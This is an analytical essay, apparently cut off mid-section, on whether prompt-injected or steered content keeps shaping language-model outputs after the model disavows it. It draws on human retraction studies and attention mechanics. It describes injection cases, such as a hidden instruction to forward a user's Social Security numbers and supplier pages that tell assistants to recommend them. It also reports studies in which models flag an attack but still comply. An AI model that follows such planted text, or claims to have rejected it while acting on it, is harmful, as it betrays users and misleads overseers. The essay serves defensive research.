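# Lingering influence of injected content after a language model appears to recover

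## Injection, disavowal and residual influence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece from the text it already has. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do agents, which are assistants that can also take actions such as searching the web, reading and sending email, running code and filling in forms. While doing this work, a model reads a lot of material that neither its user nor the company operating it wrote, and some of that material should not direct what the model does.

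*Injected content* is text, or a change to a model's internal activity, that someone other than the legitimate user or operator introduces into the model's processing. The term also covers content that researchers introduce to imitate such an outsider in experiments. It may be an instruction on a web page, a false fact, a sentence inserted as if the model had written it, or a concept added directly to the model's internal activity. Models now often write that an injected instruction looks malicious, or that an injected claim is false, and carry on with the task. Such a statement is a *disavowal*. An *apparent recovery* is the model's visible return to the task or to the right answer, with or without a disavowal.

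Injected content may still influence a language model after the model rejects it. Psychologists use the term *continued influence effect* for the finding that people keep using misinformation in their reasoning after a source retracts it. Experiments would have to establish whether language models show anything similar, and describing those experiments requires some defined terms.

### What a model reads

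The *context window* is all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including the part of the response it has already produced. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to a working memory, distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Messages and replies accumulate in the window as a conversation goes on, so a late answer can draw on anything before it.

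The text comes in messages labelled by role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists the roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. (Many other products combine system and developer messages into one system prompt.) Assistant messages are normally the model's own replies. Tool messages carry the output of programs, such as the text of a web page the model asked to open.

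Message roles are supposed to determine whose instructions a model follows. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should treat an instruction inside a tool message as information unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it. But the model receives everything as one stretch of natural language, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that applications have no reliable way to separate the developer's instructions from other people's data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but they cannot fix the flaw.

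### Ways in

*Prompt injection* exploits this confusion. Someone hides instructions or claims in material that a model will read, in order to redirect the model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. Researchers call prompt injection *indirect* when the text arrives through a source the system consults, such as a web page or an incoming email. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as external instructions gaining influence over a system's behaviour although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

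An injection doesn't have to be an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, without giving the model any orders. Whether the email is an attack depends on whether that claim is true, so a defence that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals. I would expect the influence of false claims to be harder to remove than that of injected instructions, but this has to be measured.

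In an invented case that will serve as a running example, a small firm asks an assistant to compare and rank three suppliers. The assistant opens each supplier's website. Supplier X's page has a line between the price list and the delivery terms telling AI systems to recommend supplier X. The assistant writes that the page contains an instruction aimed at it and that it will ignore the instruction. It then ranks the three suppliers. Real companies use this tactic. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that hide prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Some of these prompts tell the assistant to recommend the company first.

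Content can also be injected through a *prefill*, which is text that someone else writes into the assistant's side of the conversation and that the model then continues. This doesn't require hacking. OpenAI, for example, lets developers send "assistant" messages that the assistant never produced. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used prefills to push models away from their own stable preferences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 normally chose indie games when asked to choose between those and blockbusters. The researchers started its answer with a passage praising blockbusters. In the response they print, the model finished the passage and then wrote that its own perspective leaned toward indie games.

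Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. For the games question, it might be a paragraph weighing the polish of big productions against the originality of small ones. Some companies hide the chain of thought from users, but the model still reads it as text while it continues writing, so an outsider with the right access can tamper with it. Wang and colleagues did this too, inserting pro-blockbuster reasoning that broke off mid-sentence.

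A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. *Activation steering* pushes the model towards a concept by adding a chosen direction to these numbers as the model runs, without changing the text. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *v* the direction and *α* the strength of the push, the model continues from *h* + *αv* instead of *h*. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards a concept related to body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray mention of Snell's law, which is about optics.

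McKenzie and colleagues attribute the stray mention of Snell's law to the steering. They may be right, but Snell's law has no obvious connection with body positions, and one transcript is not enough evidence to decide.

### Residual influence

*Residual influence* is the difference between what a model does after apparent recovery and what it would have done had it never met the injected content. Nobody can observe the second half of that for the same run, so an experimenter needs a *clean control*, a matched run in which the model never meets the content. For any measurable feature of behaviour *Y*:

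residual influence on *Y* = average of *Y* after apparent recovery − average of *Y* in the clean control

The averages are needed because the same model can give different answers to the same request. In the supplier case, *Y* could be X's place in the ranking or how favourably the assistant describes X's delivery terms. The control would use the same request and the same three websites, with only the one line addressed to AI systems removed. Removing X's whole page would make a poor control because the assistant would also lack the ordinary facts about X.

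Without a control, the transcript provides little evidence about whether the injected line still influences the model. X might come first because of the line or because it is the best supplier.

An assistant that has just read a clumsy attempt at manipulation may rate X lower because of it, which is also residual influence by the definition above. A buyer might reasonably think less of a supplier that tries to manipulate the assistant, and would probably want the assistant to mention it, so the lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem when the assistant lowers X's ranking without telling the buyer why. A rival who can post a customer review on X's page could then provoke the penalty on purpose.

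The disavowal doesn't answer the question because it is one output, and the influence may appear in another. The assistant writes "I will ignore this instruction" based on everything in its context window. It then writes the ranking based on the same window plus that sentence, with X's line still there. The sentence may well help, since the ranking can draw on it too, but no one can tell from the sentence how much it helps.

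There is also some evidence that a model can use the language of recovery without actually recovering. McKenzie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on synthetic examples of self-correction. It then broke off and started again more often, but its corrections succeeded no more often than before. They tried only one training recipe, so the result doesn't show that this usually happens. Instructions to disregard something can also fail. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a system prompt told four models to treat a tool's language about strain as cosmetic. For two of them, the tool's wording still shifted their self-reports, and the shift was not significantly different from that in runs without the instruction.

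### Detection and resistance

*Detection* is a model's correct report that someone injected content or altered its activations. The word "correct" matters, because a model can also disown text that it did write. Experimenters usually ask for the report outright. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), for example, tells the model that there is an even chance that researchers wrote the start of its response, and asks for a verdict at the end. *Resistance* is behaviour that does not follow the injected content, whether or not the model reports it. Wang and colleagues measured the two separately and named the four combinations, which look like this in the supplier case:

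| | Ranking does not follow the line | Ranking follows the line |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reports the line | Explicit resistance: it points out the instruction and ranks the suppliers on their merits | Explicit compliance: it points out the instruction, and X still gains from it |
| Assistant does not report the line | Implicit resistance: it never mentions the instruction and ranks the suppliers on their merits | Implicit compliance: it never mentions the instruction and moves X up because of it |

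Lingering influence after a disavowal belongs in the top right cell, where the model detects the injection but still complies. This case is worse than it looks because the disavowal would persuade most readers of the transcript that the danger had passed. In the cell below, the user at least gets no such false reassurance.

A model can recognise an injection as a risk and still fail to defend against it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, examined 634 turns at which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had just read a tool result containing an attack. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the reasoning and the action at each turn. In 298 turns (47%), Qwen3-8B recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not successfully defend against the attack at that turn. These include turns where it carried out or advanced the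 attacker's task. In 196 turns the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in the remaining 140 the model both recognised it and acted safely. Dong and colleagues took these turns from especially hard attack settings, so the 47% doesn't indicate how often larger models behave this way.

A model can also resist an injection without detecting it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama-3.3-70B, and a version of it with extra training against prompt injection, to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model ever sent the email that the attackers asked for. But the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the specially trained version only 54.6%, a difference that checking only what the models sent would have missed.

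The common score is the *attack success rate*, the share of injection attempts after which the model does the specific thing the attacker asked for. Among runs with an injection in Dong and colleagues' data, it was 24.1% for Qwen3-8B and 0.4% for the far larger GLM-5.2, which is a real difference in safety. But the measure counts each attempt only as a success or a failure. If the line on X's page lifts X from last place to second, the attack counts as a failure even though the firm still has the wrong ranking. The boundary between the table's two columns therefore depends on how fine the test is, and a response that counts as explicit resistance under a coarse test can count as mild explicit compliance under a finer one.

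An agent that detects an attack but then drops the user's task has not recovered. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, calls for a separate check on whether the agent completed the task, and notes that a refusal may be what the attacker wanted.

### Three situations that look alike

Suppose a fair comparison does show a difference after recovery. It could have arisen in quite different ways.

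The injected content may still be in the context. In the supplier case it usually is: X's line is in the window, a little above the promise to ignore it, while the assistant writes its ranking. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) explains that a model computes its internal representation of each word when it reads that word, and does not revise it when a correction arrives. Ding also tested statements that a later sentence corrected, and in eight of nine models the old value continued to influence later predictions. In most of them, the influence came through the text after the original statement, including the correction.

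With activation steering, the perturbation may still be active after the model appears to recover. McKenzie and colleagues steered the model at every word it generated, including those after "Wait, I made a mistake!" Errors in the second attempt could therefore come from ongoing steering rather than from the lingering influence of earlier steering. The supplier case would be similar only if every further page the assistant opened repeated the injected line. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to give the off-topic text to an unsteered model. When McKenzie and colleagues did this, the unsteered model corrected itself more often than the steered one, and its corrections succeeded far more reliably.

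That control is an example of the remaining situation, in which the injected text is gone but what the model wrote under its influence remains. Suppose the assistant takes notes as it reads and, influenced by X's line, writes that X "looks like the strongest option". The software then clears the web page from the window to save space, and the assistant ranks the suppliers from its notes, so the deleted line still influences the ranking. This happens constantly with long-running agents. Anthropic offers developers tools that summarize the earlier part of a conversation or clear out old tool results, and its system drops the model's thinking from earlier turns while keeping the answers that thinking produced. Some attackers aim for this outcome. The hidden prompts that Microsoft found are written to make an assistant store a company in its memory as a trusted source, and that entry can remain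 after the conversation ends.

The firm that receives the ranking cannot tell these cases apart by reading it. Deleting X's page would help in the first case but would not change the notes.

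## What retraction experiments found in people

Psychologists studying how people handle corrections met a similar problem decades ago. A reader who learns that a report was false may already have drawn conclusions from it and may never revise them, much as the assistant's notes remain after the web page is deleted. Or the reader may remember the report itself and use it again when a later question makes it seem useful. Readers' answers alone don't show which of these happened, so psychologists had to design experiments to distinguish them.

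### The warehouse fire

The standard story, about a warehouse fire, comes from Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes their experiment. Participants read a series of reports on the fire. According to an early report, a closet contained cans of paint and pressurized gas cylinders. A later report corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. Participants who read both reports still drew on the paint and gas more often than a control group who had never read about them.

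Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, then used the story in experiments that gave the continued influence effect its name. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) includes the full messages. Participants get a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and may not turn back. An alarm comes from a stationery warehouse, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet's wiring. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders. The next few messages describe thick, oily smoke, intense heat, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. None of them mentions the paint, but paint and gas would explain all of this rather well. Near the end, the investigator sends a second message saying that the closet had been empty.

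Participants then write down what they remember, spend ten minutes on an unrelated task, and fill in a questionnaire. Ten questions are about facts from the messages, and ten require inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense, or why an insurer might refuse a claim. A scorer who doesn't know which version each participant read counts the answers consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly. The questions about whether the participant noticed any correction come last, so they can't influence the earlier answers.

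In the 1992 experiment, 64 students read one of three versions. One group read the correction immediately after the false message, and another read it much later, as the twelfth message. The control group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty, and never saw the false claim. Control participants made an average of 1.3 inferences consistent with careless storage, compared with 3.5 in the late-correction group and 4.0 in the immediate-correction group. Everyone in the late group and 90.9% of the immediate group recalled the correction, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. The false claim also reduced the number of other explanations people gave. Control participants gave 5.4 answers based on things like the stored stationery or the structure of the building, compared with 3.3 in the late group and 2.9 in the immediate group.

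The immediate correction is the most informative condition because those readers learned that the closet was empty before they read about the smoke, explosions or fumes, when the paint had little to explain. If people only failed to revise old conclusions, this group should have scored lower than the late group, but it didn't. The readers seem to have used the paint as an explanation after learning that there wasn't any. Johnson and Seifert did not measure what readers concluded between the claim and the correction, and they concede that leftover conclusions could still be responsible, though they find this implausible.

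That experiment had no group that read about the paint and never saw a correction, so it couldn't show how much the correction helped. The 1993 experiments added such a group. Among 61 students, those who read no correction averaged 3.88 inferences about the paint and gas, and those who read one averaged 3.40, which was not a significant improvement. Another group learned only that a store across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and that its manager had raised the alarm. In this group, 80% remembered what the store sold, but the group averaged 1.13 inferences about paint and gas.

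Mentioning paint is therefore not enough, and the claim has to help explain what happened. Johnson and Seifert (1994) report the same null result in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, the journal version of this work, after priming the idea during an unrelated task.

### What weakens the effect

A replacement explanation helps a great deal. In the second 1993 experiment, 81 students read a slightly longer version of the story. For some of them, a message after the correction reported that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson. The averages came out like this:

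| Group | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson | Direct references to paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Read the claim and a plain correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Read the claim, a correction and the arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Read the arson evidence, never the claim | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect. Adding the arson evidence reduced inferences about paint and gas to within half a point of those in the group that had never read the claim, but the numbers in the last column hardly changed. That column includes every mention of the paint or gas that the participant didn't mark as false, even in the free summary, so it may partly reflect people retelling the story rather than reasoning from it. Even so, an experimenter who looked only at the first column would have concluded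 that the correction had nearly worked once the arson evidence was added.

Warnings can work about as well as a replacement if they are specific and come first. In one experiment, 125 psychology students read a story about a minibus accident. Police in the story first said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home, and later said that they were not elderly. The researchers counted references to elderly passengers in the students' answers, such as saying that people struggled to get out because they were frail. The average was 5.06 out of a possible 20 without a retraction and 4.04 with a plain retraction, which was not a significant difference. Students who also read a general warning beforehand, that the media don't always check facts before releasing them, averaged 3.36. A specific warning, which explained the continued influence effect with two examples, lowered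 the average to 2.12. A replacement (the passengers were college hockey players returning from a victory party) lowered it to 2.22.

The warned students wrote as much as the others and remembered as many facts, so the specific warning didn't just make them cautious about everything. In a follow-up, the researchers gave students the specific warning and also told them about the hockey players. These students averaged 1.04 references to elderly people, against 4.64 for students who received the warning but no retraction. Students who had heard from the start that the passengers were young made none. A small influence therefore remained, and it came from 17 of the 42 students who were given both the warning and the hockey players' identity.

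*A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that warning people beforehand and correcting the misinformation afterwards both reduced their reliance on it, but that correcting it afterwards worked better.

The strength of the original claim and of the retraction also matters. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting false information in memory*, varied both. In one experiment they repeated the claim or the retraction, and in another they gave readers a distracting mental task during one or the other. Stronger retractions reduced the influence of strongly encoded claims, but even strong retractions failed to remove the influence of weakly encoded ones. Some influence seems to remain however emphatic the correction is.

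### Rival explanations

The best-known explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it, and retracting the cause leaves a gap in the model. On this account, people prefer a complete model that is partly false to a correct one with a gap, so they keep the false part. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, which argues for a version of this account, gives the example of a waterworks that shuts down after many fish die. The first report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and a later one clears it. Without the company, nothing explains the dead fish, and readers still agree that the company should take responsibility.

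This account correctly predicts that a replacement cause should help and that an incidental mention of paint should have little effect. It explains less well why retracted information still has some influence after the gap is filled. Readers of the arson version still brought up the paint, though they had another cause for the fire. Some of the minibus students still wrote about frail passengers, though they knew who was on the bus.

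A second group of explanations attributes the effect to memory. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* sets out the usual version, in which the false claim and its correction compete for retrieval, and the effect appears when the claim comes to mind without the correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) found some direct evidence of this competition in *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory*. They had 133 students read short news stories, including one in which an athlete was going to play for Boston until his agent announced that he had signed with Dallas. A later sentence mentioned "his new team", and students then had to judge as fast as possible whether a given word had appeared in the story. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, students who had read this correction were slower to recognise "Dallas" than those whose version had mentioned Boston only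 in passing. At 850 milliseconds the slowdown was gone, but they now recognised "Boston" faster. The early slowdown was not statistically reliable across stories, so it may depend on a few of them.

Nearly everyone in the warehouse experiments remembered the correction, which counts against the memory account. In the 1993 experiment, students who got the arson evidence were less likely to recall the correction than students who got a plain correction (75.0% against 95.2%), yet they used the false claim less. Remembering the correction therefore can't be all that matters. A weaker form of the memory account could still be true, because recalling a correction when asked about corrections is easier than thinking of it unprompted while explaining toxic fumes.

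Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, describe a third proposal, a version of the gap account in which an incomplete mental model causes psychological discomfort and people ease it by returning to the false but complete version. This adds a motive for filling the gap, so it doesn't really compete with the first account. The success of replacement explanations fits both accounts equally well, so it can't show whether discomfort plays any role.

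The preprint *To be continued* challenges the memory account more directly. Across six experiments with 1,446 people, participants often relied on misinformation while recognising it as misleading, and those who used it knowingly relied on it more overall. When asked why, they said it was relevant and explained things well. After a debriefing, the effect shrank most among those who had identified the information as misleading. The preprint proposes that people balance mental effort against uncertainty, so a false claim that makes the story coherent can influence them more than a retraction that leaves it less coherent.

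The reasons people gave are somewhat suspect, since someone who has just used a discredited claim may look for a respectable excuse. The debriefing result is harder to dismiss. If these participants had just failed to retrieve the correction, it is not clear why those who already knew the claim was misleading would improve the most. Some of them probably thought the task was to tell the most coherent story, and changed their answers once they understood that the experimenters wanted something else.

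More than one of these explanations can be true. The gap account best predicts when the effect will be large, at least in stories about events. Competition in memory is a plausible cause of the effect that remains after people are given a good replacement for the retracted information. Some of what earlier researchers attributed to memory failures was probably people knowingly using the retracted information.

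### Where the effect is weaker

Continued influence belongs to an older and broader line of research on *belief perseverance*, the tendency of beliefs to outlast the evidence that produced them. Johnson and Seifert describe a 1975 experiment in which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave participants feedback on their performance on a task, then told them the feedback was false. Participants still rated their own ability in line with it.

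Later studies of impressions of people gave much less consistent results. Mickelberg and colleagues showed participants 27 statements about a man named John, most of them dull. One accused him of something bad, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later statement retracted it. They also included a statement that fitted the accusation, such as one about John and his wife seeing a marriage therapist, because the gap account suggests that a claim connected to other facts should be harder to give up. The retracted accusation still lowered John's rating in one of the three experiments, but participants discounted it completely in the other two.

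Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) did find a consistent effect in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They showed people mock social media posts about fictional politicians, some of whom faced an accusation of misconduct that a second post refuted. Participants rated these candidates lower than candidates who had never been accused. The average gap was about half its standard deviation across participants (0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second). Two days later, a smaller gap of 0.27 remained. For candidates whose posts the participant had remembered correctly, the gaps in the immediate ratings were 0.33 and 0.41.

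It isn't clear why the retracted claims kept hurting people's opinions of the politicians but mostly not of John. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a claim may stick better when it matches what people already believe about a group, and many people believe that politicians misbehave. For now, the safest reading is that retracted claims reliably keep influencing beliefs about what caused an event, but their effect on judgments of character is unpredictable. A supplier ranking involves some of both, so the human results are little help in predicting which pattern to expect there.

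A correction that only partly works is different from a *backfire effect*, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without it. One proposed cause is familiarity, since a correction has to repeat the claim and repetition might make it feel truer. Sanderson, Bowden and colleagues (2023), in *Listening to Misinformation while Driving*, call the evidence for this scarce. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-tracking study, found instead that when the correction explicitly reminded readers of the original claim, the claim influenced them less and they recalled the retraction better. Other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce backfire effects, even in conditions that should favour them. In the table above, the students who read a plain correction made slightly more direct references to the paint than those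 who read none (3.71 against 3.47), but with about twenty people per group, a gap that small is not evidence of backfire.

### When using a retracted claim is reasonable

The investigator in the warehouse story first passes on reports of paint in the closet and later says there was none, without explaining how the reports came about. A careful reader might wonder which message was wrong. Suppose the reader gives a 10% chance to the second one being the error. The odds that the closet held paint are then 1 to 9. If oily smoke and explosions are nine times as likely in a fire with paint and gas as in one without, reading about them changes the odds to

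(1/9) × 9 = 1, or fifty-fifty.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound. Control participants read about the same smoke and explosions but started without a report of paint, so their odds should stay far lower. A difference between the groups could therefore appear even if every reader reasoned perfectly.

The wording of the questions adds to this, because someone who fully accepts that the closet was empty can still name paint as something that *could* have caused explosions.

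Doubt about the retraction seems to contribute to the effect, but probably doesn't explain all of it. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect was notably larger among people who said they did not believe the retraction. The minibus researchers asked 17 of their participants about this and saw no such difference. The seven who doubted the correction or were unsure averaged 1.29 references to elderly passengers, and the ten who believed it averaged 1.30. The sample is too small to settle the question, but doubt can't explain the references made by the ten who believed the correction.

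This defence also depends on the original claim being some evidence of the truth. A police report of paint is evidence of paint even if a later report contradicts it, but a line that supplier X wrote to get itself recommended is not evidence that X is the best supplier. An assistant that had correctly identified that line would have no comparable reason to rank X higher.

### What carries over to other reasoners

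The design only requires subjects to read some messages and answer questions, so researchers can give the same test to a language model, provided they keep the parts that made the human results interpretable.

One control group never reads the claim. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction usually lowers people's reliance on the claim compared with no correction, but often not to the level of those who never read it. This baseline isn't always zero. It was zero for references to elderly passengers in the minibus story, but the never-exposed students in the 1992 warehouse experiment still averaged 1.3 inferences that fitted careless storage, because people can think of paint and gas on their own.

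The questions also have to be indirect, because people guard against the influence in the answer they know is under scrutiny, but it still affects related answers. In the first 1993 experiment, 64.5% of all participants referred to the paint or gas at least once as if it had been there. Only 13.1% blamed it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, though the story did offer them faulty wiring as an answer. In another experiment, mock jurors kept inadmissible evidence out of their judgments of a defendant's guilt, but not out of their judgments of how aggressive the defendant was.

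Finally, the experimenter needs to check separately, after the other questions, whether the subject registered the correction. In the minibus experiment, the benefit of the general warning appeared only when the researchers excluded participants who showed no memory of the retraction. A reader who missed the correction can give the same answer about the explosions as one who noticed it and used the claim anyway, but the two need different remedies.

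## How a language model carries rejected text forward

Because of how a language model stores what it reads, it can register a correction as well as the students in the warehouse experiments did and still have the exact original wording available when it writes its answer.

### What each word leaves behind

The pieces of text that pass through a model's layers are *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every layer the model computes three lists of numbers, or vectors, for each token. The *query* works like a search request, the *key* like a label that requests can match, and the *value* holds the information that a match passes on. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

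output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ

This operation is called *attention*, and each layer runs many copies of it in parallel. Their output updates the current token's activations, and the next layer computes a new query, key and value from the updated activations.

A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change them and the model needs to compute them only once. The software running the model stores the keys and values in the key-value cache and reuses them for every later token.

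Suppose X's line takes up 20 tokens, and 2,000 tokens later the assistant uses 30 tokens to promise to ignore it. The promise adds 30 sets of keys and values at each layer and deletes none. When the assistant writes the top name in its ranking, its queries can match both the line and the promise. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of instruction as competing with the stored evidence, because it cannot rewrite the cache.

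### What later text absorbs

Injected text can also act indirectly. If the delivery terms come after X's line, the model can attend to that line when it computes their keys and values, so these vectors may already reflect it. The assistant could then give the line no attention and still be partly influenced by it through the delivery terms.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated this indirect influence in *Positions Are Not Facts*. They gave three open models 600 histories in which later records update earlier ones. In one history, Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The model should now answer Pixar when asked who employs the creator of Abe Sapien, but Dark Horse Comics if the question is about the earlier records.

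The researchers blocked all attention to the outdated records while the model processed the question. In one condition, they left the vectors of the later text unchanged. In the other, they recomputed those vectors with the outdated records hidden, keeping every token in its original position.

| Model | Questions about the earlier records: original vectors | Recomputed vectors | Questions about the current records: original vectors | Recomputed vectors |
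|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% correct | 32.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 84.2% | 95.7% |

With the original vectors, the models correctly answered most questions about records they could no longer attend to. Recomputing the vectors removed much of that ability, so the vectors for the later text must have been carrying the information. This information also interfered with current answers, at least in the two Qwen models (Llama's three-point gain could be chance). In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer still appeared in the visible text, as Dark Horse Comics does in the example, so the later vectors often had to supply only the missing connection to it. The updates were also not meant to mislead the model.

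Hiding a passage from a model therefore doesn't return the model to the state of one that never read it, as *Memory as a cache* (2026) also points out.

### The disavowal is more text

A disavowal leaves keys and values like any other text, and everything the assistant writes afterwards depends partly on them. The disavowal can help for this reason, but it usually has to name what it rejects. "I will ignore the instruction to recommend supplier X" puts the words "recommend supplier X" into the context a second time. Ding's tests point to the same risk, since the correction was part of the text that carried the old value forward. The pathways behind the model's report of an injection also may not be the ones that determine its ranking.

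Li and colleagues tested how well instructions to ignore injected text work. They took 822 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from long documents, and added to each document a passage that made it answer wrongly. Then they told the model to ignore the passage, quoting it in full. The model gave the exact right answer to only 197 questions, and 62% of its failures relied on the planted passage. In another test, a malicious file had redirected the model to the wrong tool in 100 tasks. An instruction to disregard the file, which did not quote it, restored the right choice in 62 tasks. In the other 38, the model still picked the attacker's tool.

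The researchers kept only cases where the injected text had already worked, so these rates will be higher than those for injected text in general. The tasks also differ too much to tell whether quoting the passage made things worse.

### How a program withdraws a premise

Older artificial intelligence programs handled retraction differently. A *truth maintenance system*, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the justification for each of its conclusions. When someone withdraws a premise, the program finds the conclusions that depended on it and drops any that have no other support. It can keep the premise on record, as long as no conclusion can rest on it.

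*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) compares how a symbolic program and a language model respond when a premise is withdrawn. In one of its problems, the rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. If B's priority is withdrawn, the symbolic program removes that premise, applies the rule to what remains and chooses B again, this time because of the score. If B had scored 4, the program would choose A. In both cases, its earlier answer does not affect the new one.

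A language model works from the original evidence, its own earlier answer and a statement that part of the evidence no longer holds. It has to identify that part, stop using it, keep using the rest and work out the answer again. Nothing in the architecture forces it to do this. It may keep a conclusion that has lost its support, or drop one that still has some, as the models Park and colleagues tested often did. The same could happen to supplier X. If X is the best supplier on price and delivery, an assistant that has properly set the injected line aside should still rank it first.

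### Adding up the influences

A simple model of partial corrections uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, and separate pieces of evidence add to or subtract from the total. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Step | Change in log-odds | Total | Probability that the assistant puts X first |
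|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the line | | 0 | 50% |
| Reads X's line | +2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Disavows the line | −1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The disavowal undoes three quarters of the effect, but X still gains 12 percentage points. If the disavowal had subtracted 2.5 instead, X would have ended up at 38%, below its starting point of 50%. X returns to exactly 50% only if the disavowal subtracts as much as the line added, and nothing in the architecture requires the two amounts to match.

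The visible effect of a leftover also depends on how close the decision was. Suppose X is a poor supplier with a 4.7% chance of coming first (a log-odds of −3). The same leftover of 0.5 raises that chance to just 7.6%. An experimenter who tests only lopsided choices could therefore miss an influence that would decide a close one.

The disavowal might instead cut the line's weight to a fraction of what it was, say a quarter, rather than subtract a fixed amount. For a line worth 2.0, subtracting 1.5 and cutting the weight to a quarter both leave 0.5. For a line worth 4.0, subtracting 1.5 leaves 2.5, while cutting the weight to a quarter leaves 1.0. Experimenters could tell the two apart by varying how persuasive the injected text is.

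There is some evidence that influences on language models really do add up in this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath, and then asked it another question. They also steered its activations towards or away from the persona. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

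log-odds = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of the steering, and the other four letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The equation predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. It also predicted how many examples it took for the persona to win out, with a correlation of 0.97.

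The fit is impressive but covers a narrow kind of behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, studied traits that a model either shows or doesn't, and found that the pattern breaks down under very strong steering. Each successive example also adds less than the one before, unlike the fixed steps in the table. Most importantly here, every example supported the persona and none retracted anything. The closest they came to testing a correction was to steer the model against the persona while the examples supported it. The model then needed more examples before it adopted the persona, as the equation predicts. Whether a sentence such as "ignore that" subtracts in the same way remains untested.

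### Where an irrelevant number takes effect

The equation describes the model's outward behaviour. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the internal route by which irrelevant content reaches an answer. They used *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to move towards an unrelated number. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions, which each had nine possible answers. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the sentence contained either 15 or 49. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the number.

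On average, the estimates of all four models tested, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, moved towards the number. High numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average estimate by about 20% of the range of options, which would be about seven days if the options ran from 15 to 49 days. They raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average estimate by about 2% of the range.

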